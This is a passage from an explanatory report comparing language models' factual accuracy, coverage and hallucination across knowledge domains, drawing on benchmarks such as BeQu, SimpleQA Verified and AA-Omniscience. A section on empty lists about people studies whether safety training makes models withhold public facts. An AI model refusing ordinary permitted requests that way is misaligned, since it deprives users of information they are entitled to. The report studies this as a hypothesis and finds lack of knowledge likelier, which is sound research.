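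Marchesin and colleagues also tried a shortcut, grouping similar subjects and assuming that accuracy is about the same within a group, such as biology or politics. Subjects that shared many predicates did form coherent groups, but the groups gave no indication of accuracy, and they conclude that the assumption of uniform accuracy within a domain often fails. This evidence is weakened by their large test collections, which contained errors planted at random and so, by design, unrelated to domain. Still, it is a reason to doubt that "sports" or "business" has a single level of accuracy rather than a mixture of easy and hard statements.

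Newer work replaces the confidence interval with a credible interval, which starts from a prior assumption about the accuracy and updates it with the verdicts. Marchesin and Silvello (2025), in *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation*, argue that this suits the task better, because people want to know what a particular sample implies, while a confidence interval only describes how the method performs over many samples. For politics, if we assume beforehand that every accuracy is equally likely, 8 true statements out of 11 again give a range from 43% to 90%.

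The approach is useful because it directly gives the probability that accuracy is lower in one domain than in another. On the same assumption, 8 of 11 correct for politics and 78 of 103 for locations make it about 65% likely that GPT-4.1 is less accurate on politics than on locations. The table supports this conclusion about politics, which is much weaker than a claim about polarized discourse.

The choice of confidence interval will matter more for newer models. Hu and colleagues found that 92.8% of the statements GPT-5.1 supplied for version 2.0 were true, though they used a different judge. At that accuracy, about one in nine samples of 30 statements will contain no untrue statement, and the Wald formula will give those samples 100% accuracy with a margin of error of zero. Gaps between domains are also likely to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. Distinguishing a domain at 95% from one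 at 91% would take about 630 statements in each.

Anyone could make a better table for GPT-4.1 without finding the original verdicts. GPTKB's data are free to download and the code for building it is public, so they could sort the statements by a published rule and draw 470 or more from each domain. They should also add an eighth domain for films, books, songs and everything else the first seven leave out.

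## What models leave out, domain by domain

The accuracy figures for GPT-4.1 cover only what the model wrote. If it gives a footballer's nationality and position correctly and stops there, it scores 100% on that footballer, even though it has left out every club he played for. To find out how much is missing, researchers need a separate collection of reference facts about each subject. Coverage is the share of those facts that the model produces, and F1 combines coverage and accuracy in one score:

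- accuracy = statements judged true / statements the model produced
- coverage = reference facts found in the model's list / all reference facts
- F1 = 2 × accuracy × coverage / (accuracy + coverage)

Suppose a reference collection holds 100 facts about a town, and two models write what they know about it.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Statements produced | 4 | 40 |
| True statements | 4 | 28 |
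| Reference facts covered | 4 | 25 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 70% |
| Coverage | 4% | 25% |
| Ordinary average of the two | 52% | 47.5% |
| F1 | 7.7% | 36.8% |

Model B makes 28 true statements but covers only 25 reference facts, because the other three statements are not in the reference collection. An ordinary average of precision and recall would put model A ahead, although a reader learns almost nothing about the town from model A. F1 is high only when both are high, so it puts model B far ahead.

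When coverage is much lower than accuracy, F1 depends mainly on coverage. At 70% accuracy and 20% coverage, F1 is 31.1%. Raising accuracy by ten points would increase F1 to 32%, while raising coverage by ten points instead would increase it to 42%.

### Twenty models on the same subjects

Giordano and Razniewski built BeQu to measure coverage as well as accuracy. The GPTKB studies can't measure coverage because they have no reference collection. For BeQu, they drew 10,000 subjects at random from Wikipedia, keeping only those with an article of at least 2,000 characters and at least ten statements in Wikidata. For each subject, Llama 4 Scout turned the article and short extracts from the collected web pages into reference facts. The judge then decides, one reference fact at a time, whether the model's list for that subject implies it.

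An empty list doesn't affect accuracy because it contains no statements, but every reference fact about the subject counts as missed.

In September and October 2026, Giordano and Razniewski tested 20 models on 500 of the subjects, using the GPTKB prompt and repeating each test five times. They sampled 1,000 statements to measure accuracy and 1,000 reference facts to measure coverage, drawing a subject before each statement or fact. The table shows ten of the models.

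| Model | Statements per subject | Accuracy | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 67.1% | 26.4% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.9 | 70.9% | 25.0% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.8 | 39.3% | 34.9% | 37.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.0 | 52.8% | 26.9% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7 | 58.2% | 24.5% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.0 | 37.5% | 24.6% | 29.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 60.1 | 33.1% | 16.6% | 22.0% |
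| GPT-5 Nano | 4.2 | 82.7% | 8.9% | 16.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.4 | 44.5% | 6.7% | 11.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 15.6 | 18.7% | 5.6% | 8.6% |

GPT-5 Nano was the most accurate of all 20 models but third from last on F1. Google's two Gemini models had the same F1, though one wrote short, reliable lists and the other wrote lists more than three times as long and much less reliable. The top three scores are too close to separate statistically. Across the 20 models, list length and F1 were unrelated (a correlation of 0.06).

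No model covered more than 35% of the reference facts. Coverage is low partly because of the test, since the documents contain many minor details that hardly anyone would think to list, and the prompt suggests lists of 5 to 100 statements. Some of the missing coverage also reflects real differences between models. On the Donald L. Conner House, a historic US building, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote five statements and left out the architect, the address and the construction date. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave all three.

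Giordano and Razniewski also run a public leaderboard for BeQu. In late May 2026 it listed 20 models, none newer than those in the paper. They planned to accept new models after peer review.

### Ten domains and three models

To compare domains, Giordano and Razniewski tested GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout on 100 subjects from each of BeQu's ten domains. Each cell in the table gives the three models' percentages in that order. "Contradicted" is the share of a model's statements that the documents contradict.

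| Domain | Accuracy | Coverage | F1 | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 57.6 / 39.0 / 44.7 | 39.6 / 37.1 / 10.1 | 46.9 / 38.0 / 16.5 | 3.1 / 5.1 / 13.0 |
| Scientific concepts | 65.6 / 39.9 / 45.2 | 29.1 / 35.7 / 6.1 | 40.3 / 37.7 / 10.7 | 3.0 / 5.9 / 14.1 |
| Organisations | 69.4 / 36.8 / 45.2 | 27.1 / 21.4 / 4.8 | 39.0 / 27.1 / 8.7 | 3.2 / 5.2 / 11.3 |
| Works of art | 63.7 / 31.7 / 33.3 | 27.7 / 21.3 / 5.4 | 38.6 / 25.5 / 9.3 | 2.7 / 12.3 / 24.4 |
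| Cultural concepts | 61.2 / 36.8 / 37.8 | 24.8 / 22.0 / 2.8 | 35.3 / 27.5 / 5.2 | 2.3 / 5.4 / 11.5 |
| Animals | 72.1 / 46.2 / 63.4 | 22.2 / 30.4 / 3.4 | 34.0 / 36.7 / 6.5 | 3.5 / 6.7 / 10.9 |
| Locations | 68.4 / 38.6 / 43.7 | 20.7 / 19.2 / 4.7 | 31.8 / 25.6 / 8.5 | 7.5 / 8.0 / 14.3 |
| Artifacts | 68.8 / 32.0 / 32.7 | 20.0 / 24.7 / 4.5 | 31.0 / 27.9 / 7.9 | 4.7 / 11.3 / 21.1 |
| Plants | 72.1 / 44.8 / 56.7 | 16.8 / 22.7 / 3.3 | 27.3 / 30.1 / 6.2 | 2.3 / 8.2 / 7.7 |
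| Persons | 69.1 / 28.7 / 40.5 | 13.5 / 12.6 / 2.2 | 22.6 / 17.5 / 4.2 | 5.0 / 9.9 / 20.8 |

All three models are most accurate on animals and plants, possibly because of how species are named. A species' scientific name contains its genus, which determines the family, order and kingdom, so a model can write several true statements about a plant it knows little about. This would also explain why GPT-5.4 is so accurate on plants while covering only 16.8% of the reference facts, since details such as height, habitat and flowering season are harder to supply than the classification.

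Events have the highest F1 for every model, followed by scientific concepts. Their high scores come from coverage, since GPT-5.4 is less accurate on events than on any other domain. Few of its statements about events are contradicted, but 39.3% can be neither confirmed nor refuted from the documents. Persons have the lowest coverage and F1 for every model.

The three models differ in most other respects. Accuracy on persons ranks fourth of ten domains for GPT-5.4, seventh for Llama 4 Scout and last for DeepSeek. The documents contradict GPT-5.4 most often on locations, and the other two most often on works of art. DeepSeek is well behind GPT-5.4 in the general ranking but has a higher F1 score on animals and plants.

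Small gaps in this table are unreliable because each accuracy figure rests on up to 1,000 statements about at most 100 subjects. If the correlation between statements about the same subject is again 0.1, each figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. The 14-point gap between events and animals for GPT-5.4 is therefore real, but the differences in its accuracy on persons, artifacts and locations are too small to rank those domains reliably.

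Giordano and Razniewski ran an earlier round of BeQu between March and May 2026 with a different judge, Llama 4 Scout, which makes it a useful check. Persons again came last on coverage and F1 for all three models. Other patterns were less stable. DeepSeek did best on animals and third best on events, and GPT-5.4 was most accurate on artifacts. The documents contradicted GPT-5.4 most often on persons (2.8%) and rarely on locations (1.2%), so its apparent weakness on locations may come from the newer judge.

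In GPTKB version 1.5, persons had the second-highest accuracy of seven domains. The studies choose their subjects differently, which could explain this. In GPTKB, GPT-4.1 named the people it then described, while BeQu gives a model people drawn at random from Wikipedia, many of whom it may never have mentioned otherwise.

### Subjects that don't exist

GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of the 100 people. That is the right response if the model can't recall any facts about a person, but it omits useful information if the model could have recalled many.

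BeQu has a separate test with 100 subjects that Giordano and Razniewski made up. Some are plausible, such as the Valdora Strait and the Dresden U-Bahn, and others are absurd, such as the Milan Flying Public Transport System. The correct response to each is to abstain by giving an empty list. The table compares the results with the number of statements the same models wrote about the real subjects in the ten domains.

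| | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about 100 invented subjects | 213 | 1,944 | 617 |
| Average per invented subject | 2.1 | 19.4 | 6.2 |
| Average per real subject | 19.8 | 37.4 | 6.3 |
| Invented as a share of real | 11% | 52% | 98% |

Llama 4 Scout wrote almost as much about invented subjects as about real ones. It returned nothing for more than a quarter of the real subjects, but whether it abstained had little to do with whether the subject existed. DeepSeek wrote less about invented subjects but still averaged 19 statements about each. A few very long lists can distort these averages, since one of DeepSeek's lists in the domain test had 928 statements.

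GPT-5.4 is much better at not making up facts about invented subjects, though not perfect. In the spring round, which had only ten invented subjects, it made up nothing, while DeepSeek wrote 131 statements about four of them and Llama wrote 32 about seven. In the larger test, GPT-5.4 wrote something about roughly ten of the 100 invented names, assuming its lists about them were as long as its usual ones. A model with that failure rate would get through a ten-name test without a mistake about one time in three.

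A few of the names are less clearly invented than others. Andorra has no airport, for example, but one just across the border in Spain carries its name, so a model that described the "International Airport of Andorra" would be confusing two names more than inventing a place.

### What the prompt and reasoning change

The figures so far come from one prompt. Giordano and Razniewski also tried five others on the same three models. One was the prompt from LMCRAWL, Cohen and colleagues' procedure for GPT-3. Two told the model to write in the style of Wikidata or of Schema.org, a vocabulary that websites use to label their content. The last two added a list of permitted predicates. These are the results for GPT-5.4:

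| Prompt | Statements per subject | Accuracy | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB | 25.0 | 54.9% | 24.6% | 34.0% |
| Schema.org style | 22.1 | 56.7% | 22.2% | 31.9% |
| Wikidata style | 14.4 | 59.7% | 19.6% | 29.5% |
| LMCRAWL | 31.4 | 38.6% | 20.7% | 27.0% |
| Wikidata style, permitted predicates only | 6.9 | 74.2% | 12.7% | 21.7% |
| Schema.org style, permitted predicates only | 7.7 | 77.3% | 11.7% | 20.3% |

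The list of permitted predicates makes the biggest difference. It raised accuracy by 15 to 21 points compared with the same style without a list, and cut coverage by 7 to 10 points. The permitted predicates are the most common ones in each vocabulary, so the model probably states the facts that are easiest to recall and to confirm. DeepSeek's accuracy likewise rose from 34.5% under the GPTKB prompt to 67.6% with permitted Schema.org predicates, while its coverage fell from 26.5% to 12.6%.

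Llama 4 Scout had its lowest F1 under the GPTKB prompt. The LMCRAWL prompt doubled its coverage, from 6.4% to 12.8%. Its very low coverage in the ten domains is therefore partly due to the prompt, and a different prompt might also change how the domains rank.

Asking for a longer list raises coverage only modestly. For popular subjects, Giordano and Razniewski varied the suggested length from 5–10 statements up to 100–200. DeepSeek wrote five times as much, and its coverage rose from 19.6% to 27.2%, but its accuracy fell from 55.6% to 32.1%, so its F1 barely changed. GPT-5.4 went from 11 statements to 26, and its coverage rose from 20.7% to 27.4%. Doubling the suggestion from 50–100 to 100–200 added only two statements per subject, so GPT-5.4 was apparently already writing nearly as much as it would.

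In the spring round, giving Kimi K2.5 three copies of the prompt raised its coverage from 27.2% to 31.6%, but giving it five copies cut coverage to 9.4%. Giordano and Razniewski have no clear explanation for this.

Many current models can also reason, meaning that they write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users can set how much effort they put into it. The comparison of prompts ran without reasoning, so it can be combined with a separate test of effort levels. For GPT-5.4 with the GPTKB prompt, the results were:

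| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | Coverage | F1 | Subjects in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9% | 24.6% | 34.0% | 501 |
| Low | 64.8% | 24.4% | 35.4% | 456 |
| Medium | 67.5% | 26.5% | 38.1% | 452 |
| High | 66.5% | 26.0% | 37.4% | 454 |

A little reasoning raised accuracy by ten points over none, and further effort added hardly anything. The last column suggests that part of the gain came from abstaining. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 wrote about practically all 500 subjects (the output can include a few that nobody asked about). With reasoning, it abstained on about 45. Abstaining can't account for the whole gain, because even if every statement about those subjects had been unconfirmed, leaving them out would have raised accuracy only to about 60%.

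Claude Opus 4.6 responded differently. From low to high reasoning effort, its lists grew from 11 to 23 statements, coverage rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, and accuracy fell from 70.8% to 54.2%. Its F1 rose from 27.7% to 39.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 stayed between 35.9% and 38.1%, a range not much larger than the usual variation between runs. More reasoning can thus make one model more cautious while leading another to list more statements.

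*Blind Men and the Elephant* found a different kind of omission, which reasoning also reduces but doesn't eliminate. It tested 32 models on facts about which sources disagree. The best model gave both accounts on only 52.4% of the questions, and on nearly all the others it gave just one. BeQu's scores would hardly reflect this omission, because a single account can be enough for the judge to call a statement true.

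### Do models withhold facts about people?

GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of the 100 people, which largely explains why persons rank last for that model. Every reference fact about those 32 people counted as missed. Among the other 68, coverage was about 20% (13.5 / 0.68), and F1 was about 31%, close to the scores for locations and artifacts. In the other nine domains, the model returned empty lists for an average of about eight subjects in 100. Excluding all empty lists would probably move persons out of last place, above plants.

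That comparison favors persons, because the 32 people are presumably the ones GPT-5.4 knew least about. It still shows that the model's problem with persons is mainly whether it writes anything, and less what it writes.

Giordano and Razniewski suggest that safety training makes models withhold facts about people. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, partly to protect privacy. *MultiPriv* (2025) tested models that process both images and text on tasks involving individuals' private data. GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused the English tasks at moderate to high rates, which *MultiPriv* attributes to safety training, while Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models seldom refused. But the birthplace of someone with a Wikipedia article is public, so a model can protect that person's private data without withholding the birthplace.

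Training can also stop a model from stating a fact it still holds. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), further training on example answers cut a model's score on open quiz questions from 63.1% to 43.8%, but barely changed its score on multiple-choice versions. The right answer was still among the model's most likely next words, but the model gave a different one. GPT-5.4 could likewise hold facts about the 32 people that it doesn't state. The experiment didn't focus on facts about people or on safety training, so it shows only that this is possible.

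OpenAI's own tests suggest that o3 and o4-mini were not trained to keep quiet about people, since both often guessed when asked about them. The tests, reported in OpenAI's 2025 *o3 and o4 mini system card*, include PersonQA, a set of questions on publicly available facts about people. According to Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors*, o3 gave made-up answers to 33% of these questions and o4-mini to 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that o4-mini did poorly because smaller models have less knowledge of the world. These results may not apply to GPT-5.4, a newer model that may have been trained differently. OpenAI's October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card, on sensitive conversations, doesn't show how often models make up facts about people, because OpenAI measured hallucination there with SimpleQA,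 which has short questions on all kinds of topics.

AIgazine, a news site, reports that GPT-5.4 has a hallucination rate of close to 89% on AA-Omniscience, which puts it among the models most likely to give a wrong answer instead of declining. If so, 32 empty lists in 100 is surprisingly high, which seems to favour the safety explanation. But the GPTKB prompt explicitly tells the model to return an empty list for a subject it doesn't know, which makes abstaining much easier than in an ordinary quiz.

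Lack of knowledge is the likelier main cause. Persons also come last for DeepSeek, and caution can hardly explain that, because DeepSeek writes freely about subjects that don't exist. Only 28.7% of what it writes about persons is confirmed, its lowest figure in any domain. GPT-5.4 returns empty lists for most invented subjects, so its empty lists can reflect a lack of knowledge. When reasoning led it to abstain on about 45 of the 500 random subjects, its coverage hardly changed, which suggests that it had little knowledge of them to begin with.

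People may be harder for a model to describe than elections or species when it recalls nothing about them. The title of an article about an election usually contains the year and the country, and a species name contains the genus, but a personal name gives almost no clue to the person's job or birthplace. A model that recalls nothing about a minor politician either abstains, as GPT-5.4 often does, or guesses, as DeepSeek does.

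Researchers could test the two explanations on the 32 people. If privacy training caused the empty lists, they should be more common for living people than for dead ones, and some should belong to well-known people. If the model lacks the facts, the empty lists should belong to obscure people of any period. Multiple-choice questions would be a more direct test. If GPT-5.4 picked the right birthplaces and occupations well above chance for people it had written nothing about, the model would contain more facts about them than its empty lists suggest.

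## Whether question tests rank the domains the same way

The domain figures for GPT-4.1 and in BeQu come from open lists, in which a model writes whatever it can about a subject. Most tests of factual knowledge use specific questions, such as which university David Hibbett got his bachelor's degree from. If both methods put the same domains at the top and bottom, the ranking would probably reflect the models and not the method. That comparison is mostly impossible, because the largest question tests report either no accuracy by topic or only a ranking of models within each topic. Smaller tests and single-domain extractions allow some comparison, but their results don't show a consistent order.

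### Volunteered and requested facts

When a model writes an open list, it selects which facts to include. When a user asks a question, the user selects the fact, whether or not the model would have listed it. This difference alone can make listed facts look more accurate. Suppose there are 100 questions a user might ask about a town, and a model can answer 30 correctly. Asked for a list, it writes 20 statements, mostly easy ones like the country and the region, and 16 are true. Its listed facts are 80% accurate, but it has only a 30% chance of correctly answering a question picked at random from the 100.

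Real models show gaps of this size. The table compares Hu and colleagues' hand checks of GPTKB-style lists with two question tests. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) built the first, *SimpleQA Verified*, from an older OpenAI test. The second, FACTS Parametric, is the part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) that models must answer from memory.

| Model | Volunteered statements judged true | SimpleQA Verified, correct | FACTS Parametric, correct |
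|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75% | 39.8% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.5% | not tested | 43.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 70.5% | 17.3% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 86.5% | 10.2% | not tested |

GPT-5 Nano has the most accurate lists but the worst score on questions. It declined to answer 58% of the questions, and even when it did answer, it was right only 24.2% of the time. GPT-5.1 wrote more accurate lists than GPT-4.1 but answered fewer FACTS questions correctly. Declining to answer doesn't explain this gap either, because GPT-5.1 was also less accurate on the questions it attempted (48.7% against 53.6%). The accuracy of a model's lists is therefore a poor predictor of whether it can supply a fact that someone needs.

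The gap also arises because both question tests leave out easy questions on purpose, whereas Hu and colleagues sampled from everything the models wrote. To separate this effect from that of choice, researchers could turn BeQu's reference facts into questions, since nobody selected those facts for difficulty.

### Three large question tests

OpenAI's older test is SimpleQA, from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). It has 4,326 short questions, hard enough that GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50% at the time. Haas and colleagues found a lot of repetition in it, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026), an audit of SimpleQA, counts 406 geography questions. If all 119 are among them, they make up 29% of the topic, and a model's geography score would depend heavily on whether it knows when Colombian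 municipalities were founded.

SimpleQA Verified is a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 of these questions. A second model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, with an accepted range for most numbers. The main score is an F1 that combines the share correct among all questions with the share correct among those attempted. The topics are better balanced than in the original set, but the paper doesn't report accuracy by topic. With ten topics of about 100 questions each, the accuracy for each topic would have a margin of error of up to ten points.

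FACTS Parametric has 2,104 questions about facts that many users want to know and that Wikipedia covers. Its designers kept only questions that five open models had all got wrong, and three people then checked each one. The paper reports how many questions cover politics, sports, technology and other topics, but again doesn't report how accurate models are on each topic.

AA-Omniscience, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced for the testing firm Artificial Analysis, comes closest to a comparison of domains. GPT-5 wrote its 6,000 questions from professional and academic sources. They cover business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The prompt tells models that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, and the scoring rule enforces this:

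- index = 100 × (correct answers − incorrect answers) / all questions
- hallucination rate = incorrect answers / all questions not answered correctly

Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly in November 2025. Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64%, so it was wrong on about 39% of all questions and its index was about 0. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, so its index was about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus got only 36% right but declined to answer more often, and its index of 4.8 was the highest of all.

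Scores have risen much since then. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page with an index of 44. Claude Fable 5.1 was just behind with 43 and had the highest accuracy, 67%. Its index and accuracy imply that it answered 24% of the questions wrong, so it still gave a wrong answer to nearly three quarters of the questions it didn't get right.

| | SimpleQA Verified | FACTS Parametric | AA-Omniscience |
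|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 | 2,104 | 6,000 |
| Source of the questions | people, for SimpleQA | interests of many users | GPT-5, from specialist texts |
| Best share correct at publication | 55.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 76.4% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 39% (Grok 4 and GPT-5) |
| Results by topic | none | none | models compared within each domain |

AA-Omniscience presents its domain results as a grid that colours the best model in each domain green and the worst red. The colours show which model leads in law, but not whether that model is better at law than at business. In the first round, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast was sixteenth overall but seventh in science. Because the index rewards abstention, a model can also lead a domain by abstaining more often than its rivals there, without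 knowing more.

Anyone can download 600 of the questions, a tenth of the total, and calculate ordinary percentages by domain. But each domain has only about 100 of these questions, and Jackson and colleagues warn that domain results from this set are unreliable.

### Smaller tests that separate topics

Two older projects divided their material by domain. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) drew questions about films, books and academic life from existing knowledge bases. *WildHallucinations* (2024) had models describe things from domains such as computing, culture and finance that people had mentioned in real chats with AI systems. Both tested models that are long out of date.

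A newer test, *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers 24 models and separates errors of knowledge from errors in reasoning and following instructions. Its 9,448 items include 48 questions about sports, 45 about art and culture, 33 about business and 31 about science. A score based on 31 questions can be off by 18 points either way. Testing 24 models doesn't reduce this uncertainty much, because they all answer the same 31 questions, and an unusually hard set would lower every score.

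*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports the worst result for any domain. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, answered none of 26 sports questions correctly. Six were about events after the model's training, so it could have known the answers to only 20. These asked about winners in baseball, American football and tennis. The model answered that Alexander Zverev beat Novak Djokovic in the final of the 2023 French Open, a tournament that Djokovic won. The planned analysis needed some correct answers, so the researchers dropped sports, and the main results cover only the four other domains.

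Much larger numbers are available for one special kind of fact, references to academic papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) gives the share of references that models invented in each field:

| Field | Invented references |
|---|---|
| Language processing and AI | 26.6% |
| Biomedical research | 39.4% |
| Climate and environmental science | 41.8% |
| Structural engineering | 50.1% |

The published test statistics imply a sample of about 70,000 references, so chance can't account for a gap of 23.5 points. The study's explanation for the order is the amount of text from each field in the training data. Structural engineers publish mostly in subscription journals, which have little presence online. But that could also make their papers harder to find when someone checks a reference, so that real papers are counted as invented.

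Something similar happened with legal citations. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that checked the laws models cited against a stored collection of legal citations. Constitutional law scored perfectly, criminal law did well, and family and labour law did worst. These differences came from how the citations were checked. The collection contained few citations to the family and labour codes, and the program accepted every constitutional citation without looking it up. When the researchers repeated the check with a fuller collection, every score was at least 0.96, and 31 of the 35 were exactly 1.

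### Extractions from a single domain

Giordano and Razniewski drew three small knowledge bases from GPT-4.1-mini, on Babylon, *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40 share index. They measured how stable the knowledge bases were but not how accurate, so their results can't be used to compare accuracy across history, entertainment and business.

Parović and colleagues did measure accuracy for books and landmarks, by comparing statements with Wikidata. Their method is halfway between volunteered and requested facts. The model comes up with the books itself, but then has to fill in a fixed set of details for each, such as the author and the publisher, or answer "None". These are the shares that matched Wikidata, counting only books and landmarks that Wikidata contains:

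| Detail | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Book: author | 86.5% | 79.6% |
| Book: character | 76.8% | 60.6% |
| Book: series | 57.3% | 46.6% |
| Book: award | 41.2% | 39.8% |
| Book: genre | 39.5% | 36.0% |
| Book: publisher | 39.1% | 25.7% |
| **All book details** | **59.2%** | **50.0%** |
| Landmark: country | 91.2% | 85.2% |
| Landmark: architect | 59.7% | 37.1% |
| Landmark: city | 56.5% | 45.6% |
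| Landmark: organization | 48.2% | 25.6% |
| Landmark: style | 23.9% | 13.3% |
| **All landmark details** | **63.1%** | **49.8%** |

Llama scores four points higher on landmarks than on books, but only because of the mix of details in the questions. If every kind of detail counted equally, it would score 56.7% on books and 55.9% on landmarks. Qwen's overall scores for the two domains are nearly equal, and equal weighting would put books almost seven points ahead.

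All these figures are also too low. Parović and colleagues checked 180 of Llama's book statements that had no match in Wikidata and found 103 correct. Some used different words, such as "historical fiction" where Wikidata has "historical novel". Others gave facts that Wikidata lacked. For *The Age of Innocence*, Wikidata listed Aurum Press as the publisher, while Llama gave D. Appleton & Company, which is also right. If the same proportion holds for all the unmatched statements, Llama's accuracy on books is about 82% instead of 59%. The two domains can't be ranked because there was no such check for landmarks.

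### The orderings side by side

Only locations, persons and organizations appear with roughly the same meaning both among the seven domains for GPT-4.1 and among BeQu's ten. This is how the models rank on them:

| Model and measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, accuracy in GPTKB 1.5 | locations | persons | organizations |
| GPT-5.4, accuracy in BeQu | organizations | persons | locations |
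| DeepSeek V3.2, accuracy in BeQu | locations | organizations | persons |
| Llama 4 Scout, accuracy in BeQu | organizations | locations | persons |
| All three BeQu models, coverage | organizations | locations | persons |

The three domains have no stable ranking by accuracy, as the four models produce four of the six possible orders. GPT-5.4 reverses GPT-4.1's order, though GPT-5.4's three scores are within one point of each other.

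Coverage is more consistent, with persons last and events first for all three BeQu models, which otherwise differ a lot. All three were most accurate on animals and plants. These are the steadiest patterns in the data, but they come from a single benchmark with one way of choosing subjects, and none of the large question tests reports accuracy on people, events or species.

The rank of science varies. It was fifth of seven domains for GPT-4.1. In BeQu, scientific concepts ranked second by F1 for GPT-5.4 but seventh by accuracy. The categories also differ, since "science" in the GPT-4.1 ranking probably includes species.

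Sports looks weak in two studies. GPT-4.1 scored lowest on sports, though by a margin that chance can explain, and the tiny Qwen model got nothing right. But Marchesin and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 recognized far more of the true statements in a collection of sports facts than in one on mixed topics. Recognizing a true statement is easier than naming last decade's champions from memory, and the three studies cover different sports facts, so they don't establish that models are generally worse at sports. There is even less to compare for politics and business. AA-Omniscience covers business, but we can't tell from its colours whether business is a weak domain.

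### Are the questions harder in some topics?

Even a complete table of question scores by topic might not show which topics models recall most accurately, because the people or programs writing the questions may write harder ones about law than about health. Differences between the topic scores would then reflect how hard the questions are as much as how well the models recall facts.

The rules of AA-Omniscience give some support for this, because both the questions and the grading differ by domain. Questions generally may not depend on the wording of a particular source, but law questions can refer to specific sections of a text. A company's revenue counts as correct if it matches to the last significant figure, so 100.2 million is accepted for 100 million. A software version must match exactly, so "1.5" is wrong if the answer is "1.5.0". Some software answers will therefore be marked wrong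 for a lack of precision that would be accepted in a business answer.

Parović and colleagues' results for books suggest how large such effects can be. Llama scores 47 points higher on books' authors than on their publishers, a larger gap than any between domains in GPTKB or BeQu. Literature would therefore look strong on a test with many questions about authors and weak on one with many about publishers.

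One reply is that designers can select questions of similar difficulty in every topic. Haas and colleagues went some way towards this by keeping the hardest questions within each topic and answer type, using three older models to identify them. Unfortunately, such a filter can also remove the difference that a domain comparison is supposed to find. In this invented example, designers discard every question that an older model can answer, and a newer model knows everything the older one did and more:

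| | Places | Sports |
|---|---|---|
| Questions written | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Older model correct | 800 | 600 |
| Questions kept | 200 | 400 |
| Newer model correct on all 1,000 | 900 | 800 |
| Newer model correct on those kept | 100 | 200 |
| Score on the finished test | 50% | 50% |

The newer model is ten points better on places, but the finished test shows no difference. If the model had learned another 20 of the sports facts, it would score 55% on sports and the order would be reversed. The filter in FACTS Parametric works much like this one. The filter in SimpleQA Verified is milder, but its last step removed 73 questions that all three older models had answered correctly, and that step alone lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 from 58.4% to 55.6%.

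A better way to handle differences in question difficulty is to compare models within each domain, as AA-Omniscience does. Every model answers the same law questions, so their difficulty can't explain why Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and Grok 4 in health. This is fairly good evidence that models have different strengths, which helps someone choosing a model for legal work. But it doesn't show how far to trust that model on law compared with other subjects.

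Open lists avoid the problem of question writers, but their difficulty depends on which facts the model lists. A domain looks strong if those facts are mostly easy, as may be the case for plants. Researchers would get a fairer comparison by drawing facts at random within each domain, matching them by type (dates with dates, places with places), and asking the model for each one without filtering for difficulty.

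### Does the gap between domains shrink?

The three models in BeQu's domain test give a rough idea of whether better models perform more evenly across domains. The table orders the models by overall F1 and shows the gap between each model's best and worst domains.

| | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in accuracy | 30.7 points | 17.5 points | 14.5 points |
| Gap in coverage | 7.9 points | 24.5 points | 26.1 points |
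| Best coverage divided by worst | 4.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The better models have a smaller gap in accuracy between domains but a larger gap in coverage. Llama covers so little in any domain that its scores can't differ by much, although its coverage is the most uneven of the three when measured as a ratio. A gap can widen as models improve before it narrows, because a model that knew nothing or everything would score the same in every domain.

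These models come from three developers, so comparing them doesn't show how one model family changed over time. In June 2026, Giordano and Razniewski tested nine OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5. On 200 random subjects, F1 rose from 19.2% to 50.7%, with a dip to 23.2% for GPT-5, but they didn't break these results down by domain. Running the same nine models on BeQu's ten domains would show whether the gap between weak and strong domains is narrowing.

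## How often a subject appears in the training text

GPT-4.1's higher scores on places and people may simply reflect how much has been written about them. The full argument has three steps:

1. A model recalls a fact better if the fact appears more often in its training text.
2. Facts from some domains appear more often than facts from others.
3. Models are therefore more accurate in some domains than in others.

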